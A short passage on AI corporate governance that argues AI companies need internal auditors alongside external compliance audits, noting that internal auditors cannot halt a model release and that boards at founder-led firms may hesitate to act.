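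AI companies need internal audits as well as external ones. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy committed the company to a third-party review about once a year, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the review covered whether Anthropic followed its procedures and not the results of those procedures. The audits Illinois will require also focus on compliance. An internal auditor with continuing access could examine whether the procedures reduce the risk, but that requires understanding both auditing and advanced AI, which few people do.

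Internal auditors can't stop a release. They can tell the SSC that the company launched a model before anyone had accepted the risk, but it is up to the directors to act. This is a particular worry at founder-led companies, where directors may be reluctant to act against the founder. The chief audit executive could at least make inaction visible to the whole board by listing every serious finding with the executive responsible, the deadline for fixing it and the number of days overdue.
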